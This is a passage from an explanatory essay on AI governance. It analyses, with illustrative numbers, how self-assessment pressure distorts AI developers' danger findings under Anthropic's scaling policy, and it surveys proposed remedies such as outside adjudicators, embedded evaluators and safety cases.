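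Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm. A pause would avert 80 units, while a published warning with modest restrictions would avert 15. A company that judges itself might find the model dangerous only 10% of the time if that finding would lead to a pause, but 90% of the time if it would lead to a warning.

| Who judges, and what follows | Chance of a finding | Harm averted if found | Expected harm averted |
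|---|---|---|---|
| Company, pause | 10% | 80 | 8 |
| Company, warning | 90% | 15 | 13.5 |
| Outsider, pause | 70% | 80 | 56 |

When the company judges itself, the warning does better than the pause, and having an outsider judge does far better than either. The company's own pause would do better than the warning if the company made the finding more than about 17% of the time. Karnofsky's belief that nobody made an unreasonable call is therefore in tension with his case for giving up the pause. If the assessors were reaching fair verdicts despite the pressure, the distortion was a smaller reason to give it up.

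But the table assumes that a pause by one company would do a lot of good, which Karnofsky denies. If rivals carried on, a pause might avert only 10 units. Even a perfect judge who ordered a pause every time would then achieve less than the warning. The calculation also leaves out the losses from pausing models that turn out to be harmless, which an outsider who doesn't bear them might underestimate.

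Karnofsky's two arguments therefore need different answers. An outside judge would remove most of the distortion but would not stop rivals from continuing. A rule that binds every developer would address the problem of rivals, though each developer would still have a reason to deny that its own model was dangerous.

Lighter consequences may also stop working if the reports start to matter. If an alarming Risk Report led lawmakers to restrict Anthropic's models, or led customers to leave, the people writing the next report would face the same pressure as those who applied the old thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a second, detailed essay on the new text, thezvi passes on a related objection from a commenter, aysja, who argues that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities honestly when a pause depends on the answer, that is a sign that governing itself isn't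 working.

### Repairs

People have proposed several ways to reduce the distortion while keeping some of the force of a commitment, but few have been properly tried.

| Proposal | How it would work | Tried by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside adjudicators | An outsider decides whether a model has crossed a threshold | Outsiders have reviewed evidence, but there is no known case in which their verdict was binding |
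| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company with access like an employee's | Begun at Anthropic |
| Graduated responses | Small findings trigger small restrictions | In part |
| Forecast-triggered regulation | A law takes effect when forecasts of danger reach a set level | No known case |
| Retroactive if-then commitments | A developer applies the safeguards it would have promised years ago for the abilities its models now have | No known case |
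| Safety cases before training continues | Work stops unless the developer shows that the risk is acceptable | OpenAI has safety reviews, but calls full safety cases an aspiration |

*Outside adjudicators* address the distortion most directly, but Karnofsky has explained why a company would hesitate to accept even outside review. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could criticise the company in public, and the company couldn't respond without revealing secrets. Qualified reviewers with no ties to Anthropic are also hard to find, because many of its staff belong to the same social circles and may become important donors to the nonprofits that could do the work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help independent review organisations develop by promising to use them.

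Version 3.0 requires an outside review only when a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. The reviewer comments on the company's reasoning but doesn't decide what happens next. Anthropic chooses the reviewer, who may want to be chosen again. A longer fixed term, or selection by a government, would weaken the incentive to please the company.

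*Embedded evaluators* can see evidence that a company might leave out of a report. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators whether or not others did. They had started work by November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). METR's separate study of Anthropic's research had begun earlier. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish called that study a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, since reviewers with more access get a clearer picture.

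Giving evaluators access makes a company more likely to be caught if it hides a finding, but this may not be enough to deter it. Suppose a company would lose 100 units by disclosing a finding and 30 if it were caught hiding it. If evaluators raise the chance of discovery from 20% to 90%, the expected penalty for hiding the finding rises from 6 to 27, which is still less than the loss from disclosing it. If disclosure meant losing only 10, the same evaluators would give the company a reason to disclose. Evaluators therefore work well when a finding triggers a lighter response, but when the response is severe, someone outside the company probably needs to make the decision.

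*Graduated responses* reduce what anyone gains by nudging an estimate in their favour. If a company must pause once the probability of danger passes 50%, lowering its estimate from 51% to 49% avoids the whole pause. If it instead adds a tenth of the restrictions for every 10 points, the same change avoids at most a tenth of them. Painter's frog-boiling worry applies here too, because each step may be too small to alarm anyone. A developer could address this by setting the last step in advance, including the level at which work stops.

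Anthropic has adopted one measure of this kind. After it trains a model that improves on its predecessors, it waits 14 days before using the model for research on future models. Business Today reports that safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait doesn't depend on anyone declaring the model dangerous, which leaves less to argue about, but someone must still decide which models count as improvements. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models.

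*Forecast-triggered regulation* would bind rivals as well, and could take effect before the evidence was conclusive. But a forecast that triggers a law also changes the risk being forecast, which can leave forecasters with no accurate forecast to make. Suppose the risk is 8% without the law and 3% with it, and the law takes effect when forecasters put the risk above 5%. If they expect the law, they should say 3%, which prevents it from taking effect, but if they don't expect it, they should say 8%, which triggers it.

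Forecasters could avoid this by estimating the risk assuming the law doesn't take effect. That makes the trigger consistent, but once the law is in force, nobody can check the forecast's accuracy. The result would also depend heavily on who the forecasters were. Two groups debated AI risk for eight weeks in 2023, and the sceptics' forecasts would have stayed far below a 5% trigger, while those of the worried participants would have easily exceeded it.

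*Retroactive if-then commitments* argues that if a developer wouldn't have accepted a model capability in 2023 without strong safeguards, it shouldn't do so now merely because the capability has become familiar. The reason is that people judge a danger more freely before they have a product to protect. Anthropic could look up its old policies instead of guessing what it would have promised. This would stop it from lowering the standard as its models improved, but it would still judge whether a model had the capability, and one company may be unable to provide some of the old safeguards.

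Under a milder version, a developer whose model crosses a new threshold would publish what each of its earlier policies would have required. Anthropic already says its Risk Reports will address the gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Adding the old promises to these reports would show readers how much of a gap comes from greater danger and how much from a weaker standard.

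*Safety cases* deal with the grey zone by making a halt the default when nobody knows whether a system is safe. But if the developer's own executives decide whether a case is good enough, the pressure falls on the standard of proof instead of the finding. Karnofsky thinks the old policy would have put this pressure on Risk Reports, because their authors would constantly have had to argue that the company was meeting its requirements. Version 3.0 recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk, and Karnofsky compares the system he would want governments to enforce with the way the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

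A regulator with the power to reject a safety case would take the judgement away from the company and bind its competitors too. The European Union's code of practice does this only in part. It asks signatories to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, so the developer still judges first. Amodei now says voluntary commitments are not enough and regulators should be able to stop the training or release of a model that fails safety requirements. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's own standards are still "woefully inadequate", and that by staying at the front it encourages other companies to race too. In December 2026, Amodei's proposals were still an outline for legislation.
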